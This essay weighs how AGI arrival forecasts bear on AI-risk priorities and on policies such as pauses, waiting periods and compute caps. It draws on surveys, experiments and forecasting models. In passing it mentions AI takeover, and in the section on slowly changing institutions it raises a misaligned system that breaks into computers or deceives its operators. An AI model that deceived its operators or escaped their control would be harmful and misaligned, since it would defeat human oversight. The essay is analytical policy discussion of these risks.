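The statement about AGI being too far away to worry about also combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities. Suppose an engineer expects harmless AGI in 2028, while a researcher expects AGI in 2070 and thinks safety work will take 40 years. Both should disagree with the statement, since the engineer doesn't think AGI is far away and the researcher thinks it is worth worrying about. They should do so even though their forecasts are decades apart and they would want very different policies.

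At least 19% of respondents must have agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, since 42% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second (42 + 77 − 100). Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. One expert wrote that fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons were more serious than AI going rogue. Someone who expects AGI late can therefore still favour strict regulation of AI.

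Field found that beliefs about AI risk tended to cluster into two world views. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think it will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Answers about whether AGI is too far away also correlated strongly with other beliefs, so dismissing AGI as distant seems to be part of a more general lack of concern about AGI.

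The "timelines" that Field correlates with people's other beliefs are answers to the question of when we *should* build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". People who wanted it soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off misbehaving AI, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. This connects preferred policy with beliefs about control, but it doesn't show whether people who expect AGI soon think it is safe or dangerous.

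Field also tested whether reading an argument would change people's minds. Participants read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One text was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which presents a vivid scenario set in the near future, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions changed little whichever text people read. But only 87 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the test could have detected only a very large effect.

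### What EA Forum users and governance experts want

The companion to the EA Forum's 2025 timelines poll asked directly about policy. It received 39 votes, and the published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Preferred policy | Votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 5 |
| Pause AI now in some form | 10 |
| Pause if a particular event happens or AI reaches a threshold | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 12 |
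| Neutral | 2 |
| Accelerate AI in a safe US laboratory | 2 |

Of the 39 voters, 23 (59%) wanted a ban or some kind of pause, and two wanted to go faster. If the voters had been a random sample of Forum users, the margin of error on the 59% would be about 15 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because they chose to take part.

In the same poll, 27 people voted on which personal choices are acceptable. Roughly 70% thought it was fine to work at an AI company in some capacity, and about half of those accepted work on making AI more capable. Voters were more tolerant of individuals helping to speed up AI than of a policy of speeding it up. The organiser suggested that the wording might explain the difference, since the policy question was about what would be best and the personal one was about what is permissible.

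The median voter in the timelines poll expected AGI in 2035. The organiser didn't publish results that match each person's date with their preferred policy, so we can't tell whether people who expect AGI early want a pause. Even with matched answers, comparing two equal groups from the 39 votes could reliably detect only a difference of more than 40 percentage points.

People with very different timelines can also support the same policy, such as the poll's option of a pause at a threshold. Someone who expects AI to reach a dangerous threshold in 2028 and someone who expects that in 2045 can both want a law that halts development at that point. They would probably disagree about how urgently to pass it, which the poll didn't cover.

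Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked a much better-informed group about both timing and policy. It went to 229 people with knowledge of AI governance in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. They said when they expected transformative AI, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, and how they would feel about funders supporting each of 53 goals. These answers could show whether people who expect transformative AI sooner want different policies. But Rethink Priorities has put no findings on its public page, and people have to request access to see even a summary. The answers are also four years old, and most or all of them predate ChatGPT.

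### Telling people that AI will arrive sooner

A more basic problem with all these surveys is that even if people who expect AGI sooner did want different policies, their expected dates might not be the cause. An experiment can avoid this by randomly assigning people different arrival dates for AGI and comparing their views afterwards.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether earlier forecasts change policy preferences in an experiment with 2,440 US adults, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. People who read an earlier date were generally no more worried about losing jobs and no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Reading any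 of the forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change which policies they favoured.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the survey was in March 2024 and that the forecasts named a wide range of threatened jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that readers may have found it more credible than a forecast of upheaval within two years. That is plausible, but the result doesn't establish that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 one. Two groups can have nearly the same level of worry even if only one differs significantly from the control group.

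If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. For a policy that half the public supports, an experiment of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of eight percentage points, but would usually miss a rise of three. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reading an early date doesn't greatly change public opinion, but it can't rule out a small effect.

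A bigger limitation is that, according to UC Merced, the forecasts hardly changed participants' views on when job losses would occur. People who read "2026" and don't believe it have no reason to change their policy views. Suppose the forecast persuades one reader in ten to expect AI soon, and that this raises support for a basic income by 20 percentage points among those persuaded. Average support would rise by only two points, which this experiment would probably not detect. The results are therefore much better evidence about the effect of telling the public an early date than about the effect of believing one.

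This limits how well the results apply to EA. Many people who expect AGI soon have spent years thinking about it, and some have changed careers because of it, so their beliefs are much stronger than those a short text is likely to produce. The policies in the experiment were also about jobs. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone by 2032 has little reason to campaign for retraining, but may want a moratorium, which was not among the policies in the published summaries. The experiment gives EA campaigners good reason to doubt that announcing an early date will win public support, but it can't show whether their own expected dates affect the policies they want.

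### How soon AI comes, or what it will do

People can disagree about AI's effect on the economy because they expect AI to advance at different speeds, or because they expect different effects from equally capable AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tried to separate these two sources of disagreement in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from AI companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the economists and AI experts they invited finished it.

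Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was, then forecast economic growth, employment and inequality overall and under each scenario. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

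Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in economic forecasts came from each kind of disagreement. For growth, the method works like this:

1. Each person gives a median forecast and an 80% interval, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The researchers fit a bell curve to each set of answers.
2. They work out what the person must expect if progress is *not* rapid. Someone who expects 2.5% growth overall and 3.3% with rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 14% chance, must expect about 2.4% otherwise, because 0.14 × 3.3 + 0.86 × 2.4 ≈ 2.5.
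3. They imagine picking a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's curve. They calculate the variance of the result, a measure of how widely it is spread, and divide it into four parts.

In their example, two forecasters are both unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 if it isn't.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Expected growth if rapid | Expected growth otherwise |
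|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. A gives rapid progress four times the chance that B does, so A's forecast counts for four-fifths of the combined forecast in that scenario. Combined growth is then 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% otherwise, a gap of 5.36 points. The four parts of the variance are:

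- Uncertainty about growth within a scenario: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47
- Disagreement about growth within a scenario: 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (8.0 − 6.0)² + 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.4 − 2.0)² = 0.19
- Uncertainty about which scenario will happen: ½ × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 5.36² = 4.74
- Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is: (½ × (0.4 − 0.1))² × 5.36² = 0.65

The total is 6.05. Disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounts for 11% of it and disagreement about the effects of such progress for 3%, so these two forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI will advance.

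The real respondents showed the opposite pattern. The table gives each part's share of the total variance for growth up to 2030 and for labour-force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) in 2050.

| Source of variance | Growth to 2030, economists | Growth to 2030, AI experts | Participation in 2050, economists | Participation in 2050, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 79.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
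| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 14.3% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario | 4.9% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from people's own uncertainty. Disagreement between people accounts for less, and nearly all of that disagreement is about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy.

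Economists disagree about AI progress, even though the shares in the bottom row are tiny. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because most expect even rapid progress to raise growth only modestly. Their median growth forecasts were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. At those rates, raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% adds less than 0.2 percentage points to expected growth. Their forecasts for growth with rapid progress differed far more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%.

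A comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel supports this. In February 2026 the panel's economists answered a shorter version of the survey and gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, twice the median in the main study. But their median growth forecast was 2.5%, the same as in the main study.

The method may exaggerate how much economists disagree about AI's effects. It treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, so two economists who disagree only about which of those is more likely would seem to disagree about effects. This can't matter much for growth, because economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. By a rough calculation, it accounts for about one percentage point of the 16.1%. Some people also imagined different kinds of AI within the same scenario, which is harder to allow for. Karger and colleagues think this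 had a limited effect, since respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly made the same change, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

The result also depends on who took part. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. His claim and the finding by Karger and colleagues could both be right, but for different groups. If many respondents had expected rapid progress to bring 8% growth, as forecaster A does, their views on how likely such progress was would have mattered much more. The researchers accept that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations. Their AI experts gave rapid progress an average chance of only 16%, whereas 13 of the 59 respondents at the summit gave AGI at least an even chance by 2030. Rapid progress and AGI are defined differently,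 but the study probably included few people who expect AGI as soon as many AI safety leaders do.

Karger and colleagues also asked whether respondents supported several economic policies. The last four columns show the percentage of each group in favour, except in the top row, which gives the average chance of rapid progress:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
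| Average chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Retraining for displaced workers | 72% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62% | 56% | 63% | 64% |
| Universal basic income | 37% | 35% | 39% | 48% |
| Tax on AI's electricity use | 31% | 42% | 45% | 55% |
| Guaranteed government jobs | 14% | 35% | 29% | 57% |

The public was four times as likely as economists to support guaranteed jobs, but its estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress was only four percentage points higher. That difference is unlikely to explain the gap in support. Many economists opposed guaranteed jobs because they expected the work to be unproductive, an objection that applies whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

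Within each group, people's policy views could still depend on how fast they expect AI to progress. Economists thought that rapid AI progress would raise the effect of guaranteed jobs on labour-force participation in 2030 from one percentage point to two. An economist who became convinced that rapid progress was coming might therefore see more value in the policy. The researchers compared the growth and employment forecasts of people who gave rapid progress a higher or lower chance, but did not compare their support for policies.

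For EA, the study is most useful as a reason to ask people what they expect AGI to do as well as when they expect it. The same distinction could explain why expected arrival dates accounted for so little of the variation in risk estimates at the summit. Suppose one person thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and, if it does, a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, while another puts those chances at 20% and 40%. The first person therefore puts the risk of catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2035 at 1.2%, and the second puts it at 8%. The second person would probably be much keener to slow AI down, despite thinking early AGI less likely.

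## How an early or late date should change AI-risk work

People who expect AGI soon have good reason to prefer work that produces results quickly, but the date should affect their choice less than they might think. Under simple assumptions, moving the median arrival date from 2050 to 2033 changes the choice between a ten-year project and a two-year one only if the longer project would do between 1.3 and 2.2 times as much good. An early date is even less useful for deciding how fast companies should develop AI, because people who think AGI is a few years away disagree about whether to pause development or continue.

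### When a slow project is worth starting

The simplest argument for urgency is that a slow project may finish too late. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and that a project is worthless unless it finishes first. If the median date is M years away, a project that takes T years finishes in time with this probability:

chance of finishing first = 0.5^(T/M)

The median forecast among the summit's AI safety leaders was 2033, seven years from 2026. Among the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, it was 2050, 24 years away.

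| | Median 7 years away | Median 24 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of AGI | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Two-year project finishes first | 82% | 94% |
| Ten-year project finishes first | 37% | 75% |
| How many times as valuable the ten-year project must be | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Both forecasters should choose a ten-year project over a two-year one if it would do three times as much good, and reject it if it would do only 1.1 times as much. They disagree only when the ratio is between 1.3 and 2.2. Allowing for the chance that the panel never agrees AGI has arrived moves the experts' median to about 2057 and lowers their threshold to 1.2. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to pay off remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

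The threshold depends on how the yearly chance of AGI changes over time, as well as on the median date. If the chance is about 7% until 2030 and 13% afterwards, as the summit survey implies, the threshold rises from 2.2 to 2.6. If the chance instead drops to 4% after 2033 because present methods have stalled, the threshold is about 2.0.

Ord applied this reasoning to his own work. After *The Precipice* came out, he thought there was no time for another book, since a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a new book would keep 80% of its expected value. For someone who assumes a constant yearly chance of transformative AI and a median arrival date seven years away, it would keep 61%.

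### What happens to unfinished work

Work rarely loses all its value the moment AGI arrives. A half-trained researcher can still help, and a draft treaty may be useful in an emergency. If an interrupted project keeps a share k of its value, and S is the chance that it finishes first, its expected value is its full value multiplied by S + k(1 − S). The ten-year project then needs a smaller advantage:

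| Share of value an interrupted project keeps | Threshold, median 7 years away | Threshold, median 24 years away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.1 |

At a share of 50%, the two forecasters would hardly ever choose differently. The post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives a reason to expect a high share in research, since AI agents could continue work that people had only begun. A commenter objected that half-finished theory is better than nothing but probably worth about a tenth as much, and that working on it takes time away from the safety of existing systems. If the commenter's estimate of a tenth is right, the original calculation was nearly right.

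The table probably overrates slow projects in one respect, because it gives both projects the same share even though a ten-year project that stops in its second year may have produced almost nothing. People who expect AI to take over their research can make success more likely by writing down early what the problem is and what would count as solving it.

### Where extra work achieves most

If AGI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's contribution should matter more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He compared a little extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with the same amount aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that ("later"). He assumed that each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so extra work is worth less when others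 will do a lot:

value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = relative likelihood × relative foresight × (total effort if later ÷ total effort if soon)

Foresight here means how well people can already tell what will be useful. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. These imply that extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival, even though the colleagues thought early arrival was about a fifth as likely.

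In his other model, he assumes that work done now attracts more work later. He replaces the last two factors with the ratio of past effort on the two problems, for which the median estimate was 3. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and warned that using one colleague's estimates instead of another's could reverse the answer.

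Many people in EA now think AGI is more likely to arrive early than late, which strengthens the argument for preparing for early arrival. But many more of them are doing so than in 2015, so this work is less neglected. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord recommended building up people and money first, because specialised research might easily tackle the wrong problem and could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. AI experts' median date was then 2040, about 26 years away. Ord's own median is now 2038, only 12 years away, so the case for waiting is much weaker.

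Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also considers how good the future would be if AI did not take over, which most discussions leave out. In it, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared futures in which companies fully automate AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both rated the 2035 future highest. Taylor estimated its value at 1.3 times that of the 2027 future, and MacAskill at 1.5 times. They thought a very early arrival would make it more likely that a few people would seize power, while a very late one would give authoritarian governments more influence.

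On those figures, if arrival in 2027 and arrival in 2035 are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points there. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may be able to do this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. For work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, MacAskill and Taylor favour planning for arrival more than ten years away. They admit that their estimates might have been different on another day.

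Flexibility is also a good reason to do urgent work first. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2029, people who prepared for that date can start on slower plans in 2030, but preparing for 2045 leaves no second chance if AGI comes sooner. This argument fails for projects that need many years of continuous work. A movement that takes 15 years to grow, for example, can't make up for a late start by hiring more people at the end.

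### Whether an early arrival is more dangerous

In September 2022, Eli Lifland (posting as elifland) asked in *Forecasting thread* how the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI depends on when AGI arrives. He put the overall risk at about 50% and thought the date mattered a fair amount, though not overwhelmingly. In his view, a few extra years would probably help if making AI safe requires hard technical work, but would change little if it turns out to be fairly easy. He was less sure that the extra time would improve coordination. The leading companies by then might care less about the danger, but there would also have been more time for alarming incidents to convince people of it.

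Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2035, with a 40% chance of catastrophe if it comes before and a 20% chance if it comes after. The overall risk is 30%, and two-thirds of it comes from early arrival. Someone whose only aim is to prevent catastrophe should give early arrival more than half of their attention, provided the risk is about as easy to reduce in both cases.

These numbers don't mean that delaying AGI until after 2035 would halve the risk. AGI might come late because it is hard to build, in which case progress just before it arrived would probably be slower and easier for governments to follow. A ban that held AGI back until 2036 and then lapsed would not make it harder to build, and companies might have far more computing power available by then. How much the delay helped would depend on how well people used the time.

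Delaying superintelligence also prolongs exposure to other existential risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses which arrival date would minimise total existential risk. Suppose pandemics, wars and other threats carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, and safe superintelligence would end it. A ten-year delay then adds about one percentage point of risk, which is worth accepting if the delay cuts the risk from AI by more than that. Even a modest improvement in safety would justify a long delay for someone who shares Lifland's 2022 estimate of a 50% risk from AI, but someone who puts that risk at 1% would gain almost nothing by waiting.

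### Other causes, and institutions that change slowly

Some effective altruists think an early date makes work on anything except AI nearly useless. Hayley Clatterbuck, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, and a co-author answered three versions of this view in 2025:

- *Superintelligence that shares our goals will solve the other problems.* They reply that invention is only part of most solutions. AI might design cheap substitutes for meat, but factory farming would end only if laws, habits and industries changed too, and meat companies would also have AI.
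- *Misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters.* If the chance of that is 10%, work on other causes keeps most of its value in the remaining 90% of cases.
- *AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be obsolete.* If so, many of today's plans for AI safety will be obsolete as well.

They also recall Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Nuclear weapons changed war enormously, but treaties and ordinary diplomacy still mattered.

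Projects that bring benefits quickly are the easiest to defend. One commenter noted that an insecticide-treated bed net lasts only about three years. A net also protects people from the first night, so one given out today would keep about 87% of its expected value even if AGI made every net worthless on the day it arrived. That figure assumes AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median arrival date seven years away.

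Another commenter accepted that AI leaves much of this work as valuable as before, but pointed out that work on AI could still be far more valuable. Clatterbuck and her co-author had chosen not to make that comparison. They give good reasons not to call other causes useless, but a donor choosing between bed nets and AI safety still has to compare the two.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason not to plan everything around AGI's arrival. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would therefore study how to make trials faster, as well as how capable the next model will be. They also expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they want many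 defences against misuse and accidents, with a central role for society's resilience, the most neglected defence today.

Resilience work appeals to people who disagree about dates, because secure software and early detection of new diseases would be useful whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2059. But institutions limit the harm from AI only where the AI has to work through them. A misaligned system that can break into computers or deceive its operators can do harm before hospitals reorganise. Institutional reform can also be among the slowest work, so the calculation about ten-year projects applies to it too.

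Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first test of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. If later models pass such tests, the case for putting resilience first will weaken, because there may be less time to build it.

### Failed predictions and public doubts

People who plan around an early date risk looking foolish if that date passes without AGI. In the example with a median seven years away, there is a 37% chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after ten years, and someone whose probabilities were exactly right would then seem to have raised a false alarm. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many journalists reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. He fears the public will then dismiss the whole community's concerns about AI.

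Cotton-Barratt thought the fear of embarrassment could also discourage useful work. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, someone who spends 20 years preparing for that will almost certainly seem to have wasted their time, even if the work was worthwhile. Advice that is right for the community as a whole may be wrong for a student who gives up a doctorate, because the student can't spread this risk across 50 projects as a funder can.

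People also disagree about whether to publicise reasons for thinking AGI is far away. Someone on LessWrong asked how best to communicate such reasons, given the harm done if the community believes AGI is closer than it is. One person answered that the public drops words like "probably", so if there is a real chance that AGI is near, it is better for people to hear "near" than "not near". Another objected that people who can tell "probably near" from "near" are the most important to persuade, and that they will notice overconfidence. A third pointed out that the question was about discussion among people who work on AI safety, who need an accurate picture to plan well. The first respondent conceded having missed this.

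The objectors have the better case, at least for discussion within the community. AE Studio's survey suggests that alignment researchers already think their colleagues expect AGI sooner than those colleagues actually do, and keeping doubts private would make that mistake worse. Campaigners who want a simple public message can say, without committing to a date, that AGI might arrive within a few years and that nobody is ready for it.

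### Pausing and pressing on

Believing that AGI is near can make people more cautious about building it or more willing to take risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build such AI first, but he now thinks companies need to slow down.

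Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

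The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He sees more promise in waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop better ones. Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed that the law require perhaps 60 to 90. The project's median estimates of the effects are:

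| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer period generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A much stricter measure would limit the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think even that would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover.

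A delay of two or three days achieves little if the aim is to postpone dangerous AI. But Anthropic's stated aim was to improve alignment and security, and the estimate doesn't measure whether six weeks is enough for that. One LessWrong commenter says the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

Lifland and Amodei both expect extremely capable AI within a few years, so timelines don't explain why they disagree about pausing. Amodei thinks that developers who make the right choices can reduce the risks to a very low level. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would restart research as slowly as he could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second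 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying at the front to set a good example, Anthropic also drives its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

Believing that AGI is within reach can also be a reason to hurry. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that enormous investment now drives AI progress and that a pause would scare investors away, probably for a long time. On this view, a moderate risk of catastrophe now is better than never building superintelligence, because without it everyone alive will eventually die.

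Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this kind of worry baffling. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. Her argument is persuasive about a permanent halt, since people who still wanted the benefits could change the law, but less so about a long one. With a 20-year delay, a 70-year-old who hopes AI will cure their illness could die before a cure arrives, though they also have fewer years to lose if AI causes a catastrophe.

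A short deadline also makes risky safety measures more tempting. AI companies plan to use AI to speed up safety research, which means relying on systems that nobody fully knows how to trust. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years may see no alternative, but with 20 years, people could do much more of the work themselves.

### Rules that don't depend on a date

People can support a pause at a threshold, one of the options in the EA Forum's poll, without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. For example, a company might have to stop if its model could do expert virology and the company couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. The rule would place little burden on companies until AI got that far. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes a broader version called pacing, in which AI development speeds up when security and resilience are good and slows down when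 institutions can't keep up.

Such rules depend on being able to evaluate how dangerous AI is and to restrain it when necessary. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers both abilities necessary for safe development, along with finding ways to make more capable AI safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that evaluation is good enough. He criticises rules under which a company may deploy a model only after convincing outside auditors that it is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make such an argument convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure may approve weak ones. Thieves could also steal a company's research methods before it had deployed anything. Westover compares waiting for danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near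 the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected.

When to begin halting AI development depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose testing a model and enforcing a halt takes six months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow about 3.2-fold in that time, so the process must start while that length is less than a third of the dangerous level. If it doubles every seven months, it will grow 1.8-fold, and the process can start at a little over half the dangerous level. Legislators don't have to agree on the year AGI will arrive, but they need either an estimate of how fast AI is improving or a margin wide enough for the faster case.

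They can also prepare before any threshold is close. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Larsen and Dean propose one such tool, regular reports from AI companies on how they use their computing power, checked by independent auditors. Tools that took five years to build would be ready only in 2031, which may be too late for someone whose median estimate for AGI's arrival is 2030.
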